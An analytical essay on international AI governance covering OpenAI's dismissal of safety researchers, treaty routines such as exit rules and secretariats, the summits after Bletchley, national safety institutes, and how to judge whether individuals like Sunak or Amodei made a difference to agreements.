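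On 9 October 2026, less than a month after Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

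The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts may be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still disclose more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge how far each account is true, outsiders would need to see what the researchers sent to METR and what they were allowed to send. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to protect information about its models, since the embedded evaluators will see much more of it.

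Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, which matters for any agreement between companies. In the payoff example, companies keep cooperating if evaluators catch 75 per cent of violations but not if they catch 40 per cent, and staff who are afraid to talk could account for much of that difference.

The law gives these employees limited protection. California's SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. A company that admits embedded evaluators could fill this gap by stating in writing, before they arrive, what staff may tell them and who decides in doubtful cases, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

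## Keeping an agreement alive after its makers leave

When a company writes down what its staff may tell evaluators, its promise depends less on the manager who gave it. Governments need similar arrangements, because ministers and negotiators often leave office before anyone can tell whether their agreement works. Mostafa Tolba left the UN's environment agency in 1992, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol kept tightening it, and in 2016 they agreed to cut another family of gases used in refrigeration. By then the protocol had its own staff, money, meetings and reporting rules.

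### Five routines

| Routine | What it protects against | In the Montreal Protocol | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Officials leaving with the files, contacts and know-how | A permanent office in Nairobi | Governments ignore the staff |
| Budget | A new minister who has other priorities | A fund for developing countries that donors refill every three years | Donors pay less |
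| Fixed next meeting | Attention moving elsewhere | Yearly meetings of the parties | The host changes the subject |
| Legal duty to report | Parties quietly ceasing to comply | Yearly figures on production and trade | Parties report late or wrongly |
| Exit rules | A sudden collapse | No withdrawal in the first four years, then a year's notice | A determined government leaves anyway |

The G7's Hiroshima Process shows how much a secretariat can do alone. When the G7 leaders met in Canada in June 2025, they largely left out the governance of the most capable AI models (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*). But OECD staff were already collecting reports from companies on how they followed the Hiroshima code. In February 2026 the OECD's head, Mathias Cormann, called this reporting and incident reporting the most important safety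 infrastructure to build, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He thought this infrastructure might grow into an international centre for responding to AI incidents. The reports are voluntary, so a company can stop sending them.

At the same event, Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, argued that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. A secretariat can remind a party of a missing report, but usually only a government can compel a company to write one.

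### Rules for leaving

Some governments will not join an agreement that they can't leave, so exit rules can bring in more members. They also slow departures. Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. Its rules delayed the withdrawal until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election, and Joe Biden rejoined within four months. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, he had to wait only a year, because the longer delay applied only to the agreement's early years.

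Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines which exit rules would suit a cap on the computing power developers may use to train a model. He assumes that China and the NATO members have signed. An AI cap needs one kind of rule for a member that wants to leave early and another for raising the cap once AI is safer. The arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed mainly have the first kind, and none specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose.

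The simplest way to end a cap is to set an end date and let the members vote on renewal. The date is unambiguous, but developers who expect the members to vote no can spend the last months preparing to race. A fixed term also makes renewal depend on relations between the members at that moment. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and expired in February 2026.

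Members could instead raise the cap when a council of experts judges it safe. Finke expects some governments to see this as a loss of sovereignty, since they may weigh unemployment or runaway AI differently from the council. He recommends a fixed period. When it ends, a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for raising the cap. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

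He derives the four months from one scenario, in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction so far has taken about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If construction gets faster, even four months may be too long. But an election would rarely fall within such a short notice period, whereas one did fall within the longer delay in 2020. The same rule therefore can't protect members equally well against outsiders and against one another's new governments.

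### The summits after Bletchley

The governments at Bletchley agreed to meet again, and other countries soon offered to host, but the series had no permanent staff, common budget or fixed agenda. Each host paid for its own summit, chose the organisers and largely decided the subject.

| Summit | Host | Who prepared it | Word in the title | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black | Safety | Declaration on serious risks; testing agreement |
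| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | The two technology ministries | None | Company safety commitments; plan for a network of institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Anne Bouverot, Emmanuel Macron's envoy | Action | Statement without the US or Britain; investment announcements |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | The electronics and IT ministry | Impact | Non-binding declaration; voluntary company commitments |
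| 2027 | Switzerland | The Swiss government | Not settled | |

The leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit listed innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session with South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol. Sunak called a general election on the second day of the summit and lost it in July 2024. Yoon was suspended that December after trying to impose martial law, and was removed from office the following April. Neither was in power when the companies' Seoul commitments came due at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the summits continued without them.

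In New Delhi, companies promised to study AI's effects. The Mint opinion article *With China and the US locked in an AI race* called the declaration a "non-binding hymn to cooperation" and noted that the word "safety" had disappeared from the summits' titles. AI safety specialists still came, but they organised much of their discussion themselves. AI Safety Connect held a day of panels there and now meets every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the UN General Assembly.

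The series may also face competition. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in November 2026 that her country would soon hold an "AI summit", without explaining how it would relate to the Swiss one. The UN's Global Dialogue is less exposed to this risk because the General Assembly's resolution already set its second meeting for New York in 2027, so nobody has to find a willing host.

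### New governments or old interests?

Changes of government explain the sharpest break, which came in Paris. Trump's administration would not sign the French statement, though Biden's would probably have signed something close to it.

Changes of leadership don't explain the slower move towards economic benefit, which began in Seoul while Sunak and Biden were both still in office. Macron was president before Bletchley and after Paris, and he wanted investment throughout. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it saw the AI Act through and when it withdrew a proposed AI liability law in 2025. Clifford prepared the safety summit for a Conservative prime minister, then wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, for a Labour one.

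Money is the most likely reason. The Mint article put American technology companies' planned investment for 2026 at about $650 billion and argued that the White House had little interest in rules that might slow the boom. Countries without large AI companies worried about being left behind. In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* in June 2026, Britain's technology secretary promised to back more British AI companies and warned that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

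Rivalry with China also outlasts individual presidents. The Japanese newspaper Sekai Nippo traces American resistance to a belief that international rules would bind the United States and help China, which was also Trump's complaint about the Paris climate agreement. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that if killer robots must exist, he would prefer American ones to Chinese ones. Chinese officials suspect that American warnings about AI are a way to contain China. A different American president would face the same suspicion, but might not reject international rules so publicly.

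Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, changed course on AI within months. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* found that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By November he was calling for international limits, and he told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The summer's incidents and a run of cyberattacks had changed what he had to worry about. So interests can bring safety back as well as push it aside, but an agreement that relies on them will lapse between crises.

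### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. A new government can forget a declaration, but it has to decide what to do with these institutes because they employ people who test models.

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. With the last change, the Labour government dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work and added criminal misuse of AI. But the institute kept its budget, its technical staff, its access to the companies' models and its chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom Sunak had appointed. It also focused even more on dangerous abilities.

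The American institute lost more. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks of Trump's inauguration. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its name has since changed again to end in "Super Intelligence". A former official who took the OECD's AI principles to the 2019 G20 summit wrote in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo that the focus had shifted from safety towards national security and competition. The institute's budget is about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It still tests companies' new models before release.

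Both institutes probably survived because their work was useful to ministers who disliked the word "safety". A test of whether a model can help someone hack a power station is useful both to a government worried about accidents and to one worried about China. The new governments had no similar use for work on bias.

The network of AI safety institutes shows the same pattern. Ten governments and the EU agreed in Seoul to build it, and the United States chaired its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. Members later ran joint tests of AI agents. In December 2025 they replaced "safety institutes" in the network's name with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain took over as coordinator. The United States stayed in the network, though it might have left under the old name.

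### Have the talks achieved anything?

In November 2026 a panel of experts rated the whole effort poorly. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, chaired the 12-person panel for the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses AI every five years (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

The Russian newspaper Kommersant, drawing on Japan's Yomiuri, reported the panel's judgement that international talks on AI safety had "brought no progress". The panel criticised the summits' declarations for having neither legal force nor any effect on norms. It observed that discussion had moved from safety to economic gains, that the United States and China treated AI as a contest they had to win, and that workable rules would need both countries' cooperation. The panel's own list of main findings, reproduced in *AI100 longitudinal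 study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is milder. The panel found that AI governance is piecemeal, that governments increasingly see it as a security matter, and that they agree on little about where it should lead.

The panel is right if progress means binding limits on the companies that build the most capable models, because no international agreement sets such limits. Even the Council of Europe's convention, the only binding text, has no provision for monitoring AI research and development, as OhmyNews noted in *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*.

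The claim about norms is weaker. Most companies that signed the Seoul commitments published safety policies, and the EU and California then wrote such policies into their rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that government-backed safety or security institutes had spread to more countries, and Malaysia used its turn as chair of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, to set up a regional safety network. The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report. Several governments can now test frontier models before release, which none could do in 2022. But no institute can stop a release, and the summits may only have sped up work that governments would have begun anyway.

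Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, offers a more optimistic case from another forum. His group read 71 official G20 documents on AI from 2016 to 2024 and found that each presidency built on the previous one's work and that none of the documents described AI as a race. This is good evidence that a group with a rotating presidency can preserve its language, but poor evidence of cooperation, because diplomats routinely keep rivalry out of joint texts and the United States and China were fighting over chips during those years.

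### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to use the G20's regularity. Britain holds the presidency in 2027, and he hopes that leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
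- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science, medicine and the public, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Several features of Burnham's plan address what the earlier summits lost, whether or not his officials intended this. The G20 presidency passes on by agreement, to South Korea in 2028, so the subject does not depend on a country volunteering to take it up. Public benefit is one of the four guardrails, which gives governments that care mostly about growth a reason to sign while keeping safety in the text. Technical work also comes first, with the AI Security Institute due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute survived a change of government better than any other part of the Bletchley effort.

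Burnham also wants to work between summits. In September he pointed to the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, which drew up principles for each country to carry out, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The Financial Stability Board is a better precedent from the same crisis. At the London summit that Gordon Brown hosted in April 2009, G20 leaders created the board to monitor the financial system. Brown lost office 13 months later, but the board still has a secretariat in Basel and reports to the G20.

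The compact has no equivalent yet. The G20 has no permanent staff, and Burnham has not proposed a common budget, a legal duty to report or exit rules. The new Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, depends on his remaining prime minister. The British institute could act as a secretariat, but other governments may not accept one that answers to a single member.

The G20 also works by consensus, and Trump, who dismissed the calls for guardrails in September, will still be president in November 2027. Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* reported that Narendra Modi asked the G20 for a global AI compact with human oversight in November 2025. His own summit three months later ended with a non-binding text. Burnham has a year to prepare and more frightening incidents to point to, but he needs the same governments to sign.

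If Trump won't accept limits, Britain could still ask for routines that don't threaten the American lead. A small office with several years' funding, a common form for reporting incidents and a review at South Korea's summit in 2028 would require little from the United States. Governments could add stricter duties later, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did, and the office would remain if Burnham left.

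## Judging whether a person made the difference

If the G20 sets up a permanent AI office during Britain's presidency, many people will credit Andy Burnham. Whether he deserves the credit depends on what another prime minister would have done after the same incidents and with the same testing institute. A person's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Historians can only estimate what would have happened, and scholars disagree about how often one person's absence would have changed much.

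### Moravcsik's argument

Oran Young and many others hold that skilled individuals are often necessary for governments to agree. The American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, in *A New Statecraft?* (1999), objected that hardly anyone had tested this properly. He was writing about officials of international organisations, but his reasoning also fits scientists, brokers and anyone else who enters a negotiation without a government's powers. It runs as follows:

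1. People without votes, money or the means to threaten can influence governments only through information and ideas. They can propose a deal, mediate between the parties or mobilise support at home.
2. They therefore matter only if governments are short of proposals, compromises or supporters, and this shortage is what prevents a good deal.
3. They must also be better placed than any government to supply what is missing.
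4. Governments seldom need this help. They have far more staff, experts and contacts than any outsider, and those that most want a deal have good reason to do the work themselves.
5. So an outsider's efforts are usually redundant, because somebody else would have done the same, or futile, because governments don't want what the outsider proposes.

The fourth step is the one open to dispute, because it is a factual claim that may be true of only some negotiations.

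Moravcsik also distinguishes activity from influence. Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, chaired the committee that drew up the plan for a European currency, and an associate said he had written every phrase of its report. But when Moravcsik interviewed members of the committee, including Delors, none could recall a significant proposal that Delors had introduced or blocked.

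### Five European negotiations

Moravcsik tested his argument on the five main negotiations that built the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. Community officials had no formal power in these talks, so any influence they had must have come from information and ideas.

| Negotiation | Official who got the credit | What the official wanted | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Rome, 1955–57 | Jean Monnet, who had headed the coal and steel authority | An atomic energy body, without a common market | Created both; the common market became the important one |
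| Farm policy, 1960s | Walter Hallstein and Sicco Mansholt of the Commission | Low support prices and openness to imports | Chose high prices and protection |
| European Monetary System, 1978–79 | Roy Jenkins, Commission president | Monetary integration, with large transfers to poorer countries | France and Germany designed the system and ignored the transfers |
| Single European Act, mid-1980s | Delors and Arthur Cockfield of the Commission | A single market (Delors at first preferred other reforms) | Adopted it |
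| Maastricht Treaty, 1991 | Delors | A currency union on terms closer to French and Italian wishes | Accepted most of Germany's terms |

Monnet is the most surprising case because many people regard him as the founder of European integration. Moravcsik found that German and Dutch politicians had proposed the common market, while Monnet was privately urging heads of government to drop it.

He also checked whether the same officials succeeded repeatedly, as they should if their skill explained the agreements. Hallstein seemed to succeed for years, but in 1965 he tried to link the farm agreement to central financing. France boycotted the Community's meetings for six months, and Hallstein lost his job. Monnet and Delors also had a success followed by failures, which suggests that their successes depended largely on circumstances.

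The Single European Act is the exception. Creating a single market required nearly 300 separate measures, from customs forms to food standards. Different ministries were responsible for them, and many were protecting the industries they regulated. The large companies that would gain most had not organised themselves. No national minister had both the knowledge and the incentive to combine the measures, but the Commission did, because it was small and dealt with all of them. Moravcsik concludes that the Commission and the European Parliament made the agreement broader and probably quicker, but did not change who gained most from it, and that national leaders settled the main bargains themselves once they were paying attention.

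Even here he credits the institutions more than the people. Delors's colleagues had been working on similar packages before he arrived.

### Young's reply

Young replied in the same journal later that year that Moravcsik had missed the essential work of an entrepreneurial leader, which is to help governments out of deadlock. Governments threaten, promise and commit themselves publicly to get a larger share, and these tactics can leave all of them stuck. Young cited the years governments had spent negotiating nuclear arms and trade agreements, and failures such as the climate talks, as signs that bargaining between states is difficult enough for a skilled third party to matter.

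Moravcsik (1999), in *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, replied that he had tested the idea that governments need an honest broker. If they did, they would misjudge one another's wishes, fail to produce compromises themselves and trust international officials more than each other. The broker would also matter most in fights over shares, such as those over farm prices. He found none of this in the European talks. He also doubted that mediators learn much, because a government that hides its limits from rivals has a similar reason to hide them from a mediator, as Young himself had pointed out.

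Moravcsik thought talks usually drag on because domestic politics don't yet let governments accept a deal. Nuclear arms talks moved slowly until Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims, and then finished almost at once. This example weakens the case that mediators matter, but it still credits an individual, a head of government. The two scholars also agreed that influence varies between negotiations, and that researchers should ask who the entrepreneur was, whether a national leader or a scientist.

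Moravcsik's evidence is strong for the European Community, but he concedes that about a dozen European democracies with 40 years of practice may find it unusually easy to negotiate with each other. Foreigners could use parliaments and newspapers to learn what those governments wanted, which is much harder to do with China. He points out that each of the five negotiations included rejected proposals as well as accepted ones, so it is possible to see whose ideas won. But because all five ended in agreement, they can't show whether a better mediator would have rescued talks that failed.

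His fourth step was probably false of AI in 2023. Few governments employed anyone who could test a frontier model, and the British government needed Matt Clifford's contacts to reach the companies. Like the single market, AI also cut across many ministries. Moravcsik expects such openings for individuals to be brief, because governments soon organise themselves and take over. That fits the change from scientists and investors in 2023 to treasury officials in 2026. But governments still know less than the companies about unreleased models, so company staff and embedded evaluators can still supply information that officials lack.

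### A procedure for one person and one outcome

The exchange suggests how to examine a claim that somebody "made" an agreement happen.

1. State the outcome exactly. "China signed the declaration on 1 November 2023" can be checked, while "China came to the table" can mean almost anything.
2. Name the next most likely person or route. The comparison should be with a deputy, a rival host or another forum, not with an empty chair.
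3. Look for dated drafts, invitations and minutes. A proposal that an official wrote before the negotiation is much better evidence than one that surfaced afterwards.
4. Check whether others were already moving. If they were, the person may have joined a change or announced it.
5. Decide whether the person changed the outcome, its timing or only its wording. In a note to *Political leadership and regime formation*, Young similarly separates whether governments agree from when they do so and what the agreement contains.

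A change in timing can matter a great deal. If companies would eventually admit outside evaluators anyway, a person who gets them admitted a year earlier still changes what happens during that year.

### How far a document should change a belief

Step three often produces a document that looks conclusive. Suppose an expert wrote a memo before a summit and one clause of the final text matches it. Before seeing the memo, an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the expert was decisive, meaning that the clause would not have been in the text without the expert. A match is 80 per cent likely if the expert was decisive, and still 20 per cent likely if the expert was not, because other people may have suggested the same thing.

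The chance that the expert was decisive and the clause matches is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that the expert was not decisive and the clause matches anyway is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Since the clause does match, the analyst's belief that the expert was decisive rises from 0.3 to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. That still leaves more than a one in three chance that the expert was not decisive.

The result also depends on the starting belief. Moravcsik found that outsiders played a significant role in one of five European negotiations. An analyst who therefore starts from a probability of 0.2 ends at 0.5 after the same match.

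The table shows the effect of other evidence on a starting belief of 0.3, using invented but plausible percentages.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the expert was decisive | Likelihood if not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause matches the expert's earlier memo | 80% | 20% | 0.63 |
| The clause matches, but many people were using the same words | 80% | 60% | 0.36 |
| The expert claims credit in a memoir | 90% | 70% | 0.36 |
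| Minutes show a delegate proposing the clause from the memo | 40% | 5% | 0.77 |
| The clause does not match the memo | 20% | 80% | 0.10 |

A memoir is weak evidence that its author made the difference, because people tend to claim credit whether or not they were decisive. Even an honest author who spent a year on a clause remembers their own meetings and never saw the others. Evidence is strong only when we would be surprised to find it if the claim were false.

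For the same reason, a participant's modest account of their own role is more informative than a boastful one. Jenkins later estimated that he was responsible for less than 25 per cent of the French and German monetary proposals of 1978. Moravcsik thinks even that is too high, but few people who had been decisive would have given so low an estimate.

An analyst must also avoid counting one source several times. If the expert's memoir, a newspaper interview and a friendly profile all repeat the same recollection, treating them as three separate pieces of evidence would raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.48 instead of the correct 0.36.

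### Leaders who died in office

Case studies always rely on someone's judgement of what would have happened without the person. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, the economists Jones and Olken (2005) found a way to observe something close to this. To test whether national leaders affect economic growth, they studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. Comparing growth before and after every change of leader would have been misleading, since voters often remove leaders during recessions.

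Jones and Olken collected data on leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 57 usable cases of a leader dying in office. They left out assassinations, which can have political causes. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, excluding the year of the death. If leaders don't matter, these changes should be no larger than the country's usual variation in growth.

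The changes were larger. Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation better (better than about five in six) adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. In Mozambique, income per person shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Growth did not change on average across the 57 deaths, presumably because some countries lost good leaders and others lost bad ones. As a check, the economists moved the dates of the deaths back five or six years and found no unusual changes.

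Jones and Olken found the effect among autocrats, especially those who ruled without political parties or a legislature, and detected none in democracies. Their result supports a middle position between historians who credit great men and those who credit social forces, which is that individuals matter when they face few constraints.

The study's data did not include brokers. By analogy, though, its findings should lower expectations of how much one broker can change, because a broker needs other people's consent and so resembles a constrained leader more than an autocrat. The findings apply better to national leaders. An agreement between the United States and China depends on Xi Jinping, whom few people can overrule, so replacing him could change it far more than replacing a negotiator.

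Even for leaders, the evidence has two limits. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after the deaths, but wars are so rare that they might have missed one. AI agreements are rarer still, so a leader's effect on them would be even harder to detect. The study also shows that leaders matter as a group, but not how much any one of them contributed. Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the effects of individual leaders in *Leader Value Added* and found that few were statistically significant.

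The method is still useful on a small scale. An analyst can look for people who left a negotiation for reasons unrelated to it. Rishi Sunak and South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol, who co-chaired the Seoul summit, both lost office over matters other than AI, and the summits continued without them. Two departures are weak evidence, but they suggest that the summits did not depend on either man.

### Whose work gets recorded

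The research is skewed towards certain people. Scholars mostly study negotiations that succeeded, and Moravcsik complained that they kept returning to the same few names, including Tommy Koh, Mostafa Tolba, Monnet and Delors. He argued again in a later article, *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, that this selective use of cases hid how rarely such officials were decisive.

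Participants also write much of the record. Cockfield, who praised Delors as a visionary president, had been his vice-president. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley correct and its results powerful, but Carnegie's president at the time had attended the summit and claimed some of the credit for his staff. Such judgements may be right, but they would probably have been favourable even if the praise were undeserved.

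Officials who leave no public trace lose the most credit. One official remembered that when Cockfield assembled the single market programme, he found many of its measures in the desk drawers of the Commission's own staff. Histories of the programme seldom name the people who had written them years earlier. AI agreements must have similar unnamed drafters. The civil servants who cleared the wording of the Bletchley Declaration with 28 governments can't give interviews about it, while Clifford, who had moved between government and business, could.

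An analyst can partly correct for this by asking who wrote the first draft and who arranged the first meeting, and by looking for a failed negotiation that involved similar people.

### China's signature at Bletchley

China endorsed the same declaration on AI risk as the United States on 1 November 2023. It is less certain whether China also joined the senior meeting on the second day. Britain did not list it among the participants, but China's science ministry said that its vice-minister had been there, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

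Sunak, who decided to invite China, is the best candidate for credit. The timeline supports this. In August the press was still reporting a meeting of "like-minded" countries. In September James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation, saying that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while excluding a leading AI nation, according to HuffPost UK. Days earlier, news had broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. Withdrawing the invitation would have been easy and popular with many of Sunak's own MPs, so keeping it hurt him politically.

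The next most likely host or prime minister might not have accepted the political backlash from inviting China to the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Liz Truss and Iain Duncan Smith, two former leaders of Rishi Sunak's party, opposed the invitation. An American host would have had even more difficulty doing so.

China needed less persuading than the arguments in London suggested. A former adviser to Cleverly, writing in ConservativeHome (2025), remembered China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, telling British visitors in Beijing that AI might bring a better future or "kill us all". The adviser recalled this about two years later, but was writing about spying and had no reason to invent it. ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview with Sunak's summit representative, also covered the surprising overlap between Chinese and Western views on AI safety. A week before the summit, several Chinese academics,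 including Andrew Yao, co-signed a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Think-tank analyst Bill Drexel told Henshall that he would not be surprised if officials had cleared it. He added that taking part in safety talks might simply give China more time.

China's readiness to attend makes it more likely that Sunak, rather than his representatives, made the difference. If Beijing was already willing to come, it needed an invitation, which only the prime minister could decide on, rather than skilled persuasion. But its readiness also limits how much credit he deserves. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI without a vote, so China and the United States would probably have accepted some common text within months even without his invitation. That resolution focused on development and, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, did not warn of catastrophic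 harm.

Sunak seems to have changed the timing and some of the wording. Without his decision, China would probably not have endorsed a text on AI risk alongside the United States in 2023 (about 80 per cent confidence). There is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that he determined whether the two countries would endorse any common AI text by the end of 2024. Clifford and Jonathan Black, his other representative, are equally unlikely to have been decisive for China, because experienced diplomats could have delivered the same invitation. The case is consistent with Moravcsik's theory, since the entrepreneur was a government using its own authority.

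### The company heads in September 2026

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival AI developers publicly supported slowing the pace of development, and two of them promised to admit embedded evaluators. They did not agree on how much to slow down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* said it was unclear how far they would go, and quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that the direction was right but the "details need working through".

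Reporters presented the day as a call by Dario Amodei followed by a series of replies, as in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). That order is accurate, but it doesn't prove that the essay persuaded anyone, because Sam Altman and Hassabis had begun moving toward similar views before they read it. Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026), and in late July he had already said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Even Elon Musk, who seemed the most likely to have been persuaded, had told The Economist in July that competitors should review one another's models before release. Sharma reports that he reshared the interview after Amodei's essay.

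If Amodei had published nothing, the next most likely initiator was probably Altman or Hassabis. The pressure from the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation would have been the same. But an invitation from Altman might have worked less well, because Musk had been feuding with him for years.

There is better evidence that Amodei affected the first concrete step. His announcement offered evaluators "employee-level access", and Altman's reply, which cites the essay, said OpenAI would do the same and promised independent evaluators with "employee-like access". The phrase is unusual, and no public OpenAI document from before that day contains such a promise. But OpenAI may already have been discussing the idea privately, since the companies' staff had been meeting for weeks.

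So Amodei probably changed the timing of the joint endorsement and the content of the first promise, but not the direction in which the companies were moving. About 75 per cent confidence seems reasonable. Without him, there is about an 85 per cent chance that the four would still have endorsed a slowdown by mid-2027, or higher if AI companies had suffered another serious incident before then.

Documents may eventually settle some of these questions. If *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers' antitrust case, survives its early stages, each side will have to hand over relevant messages. An OpenAI memo from August approving embedded evaluators would remove most of Amodei's claim to credit for the first promise, while one rejecting them would strengthen it. British government papers on Bletchley will take longer to appear, because they normally reach the National Archives after 20 years.
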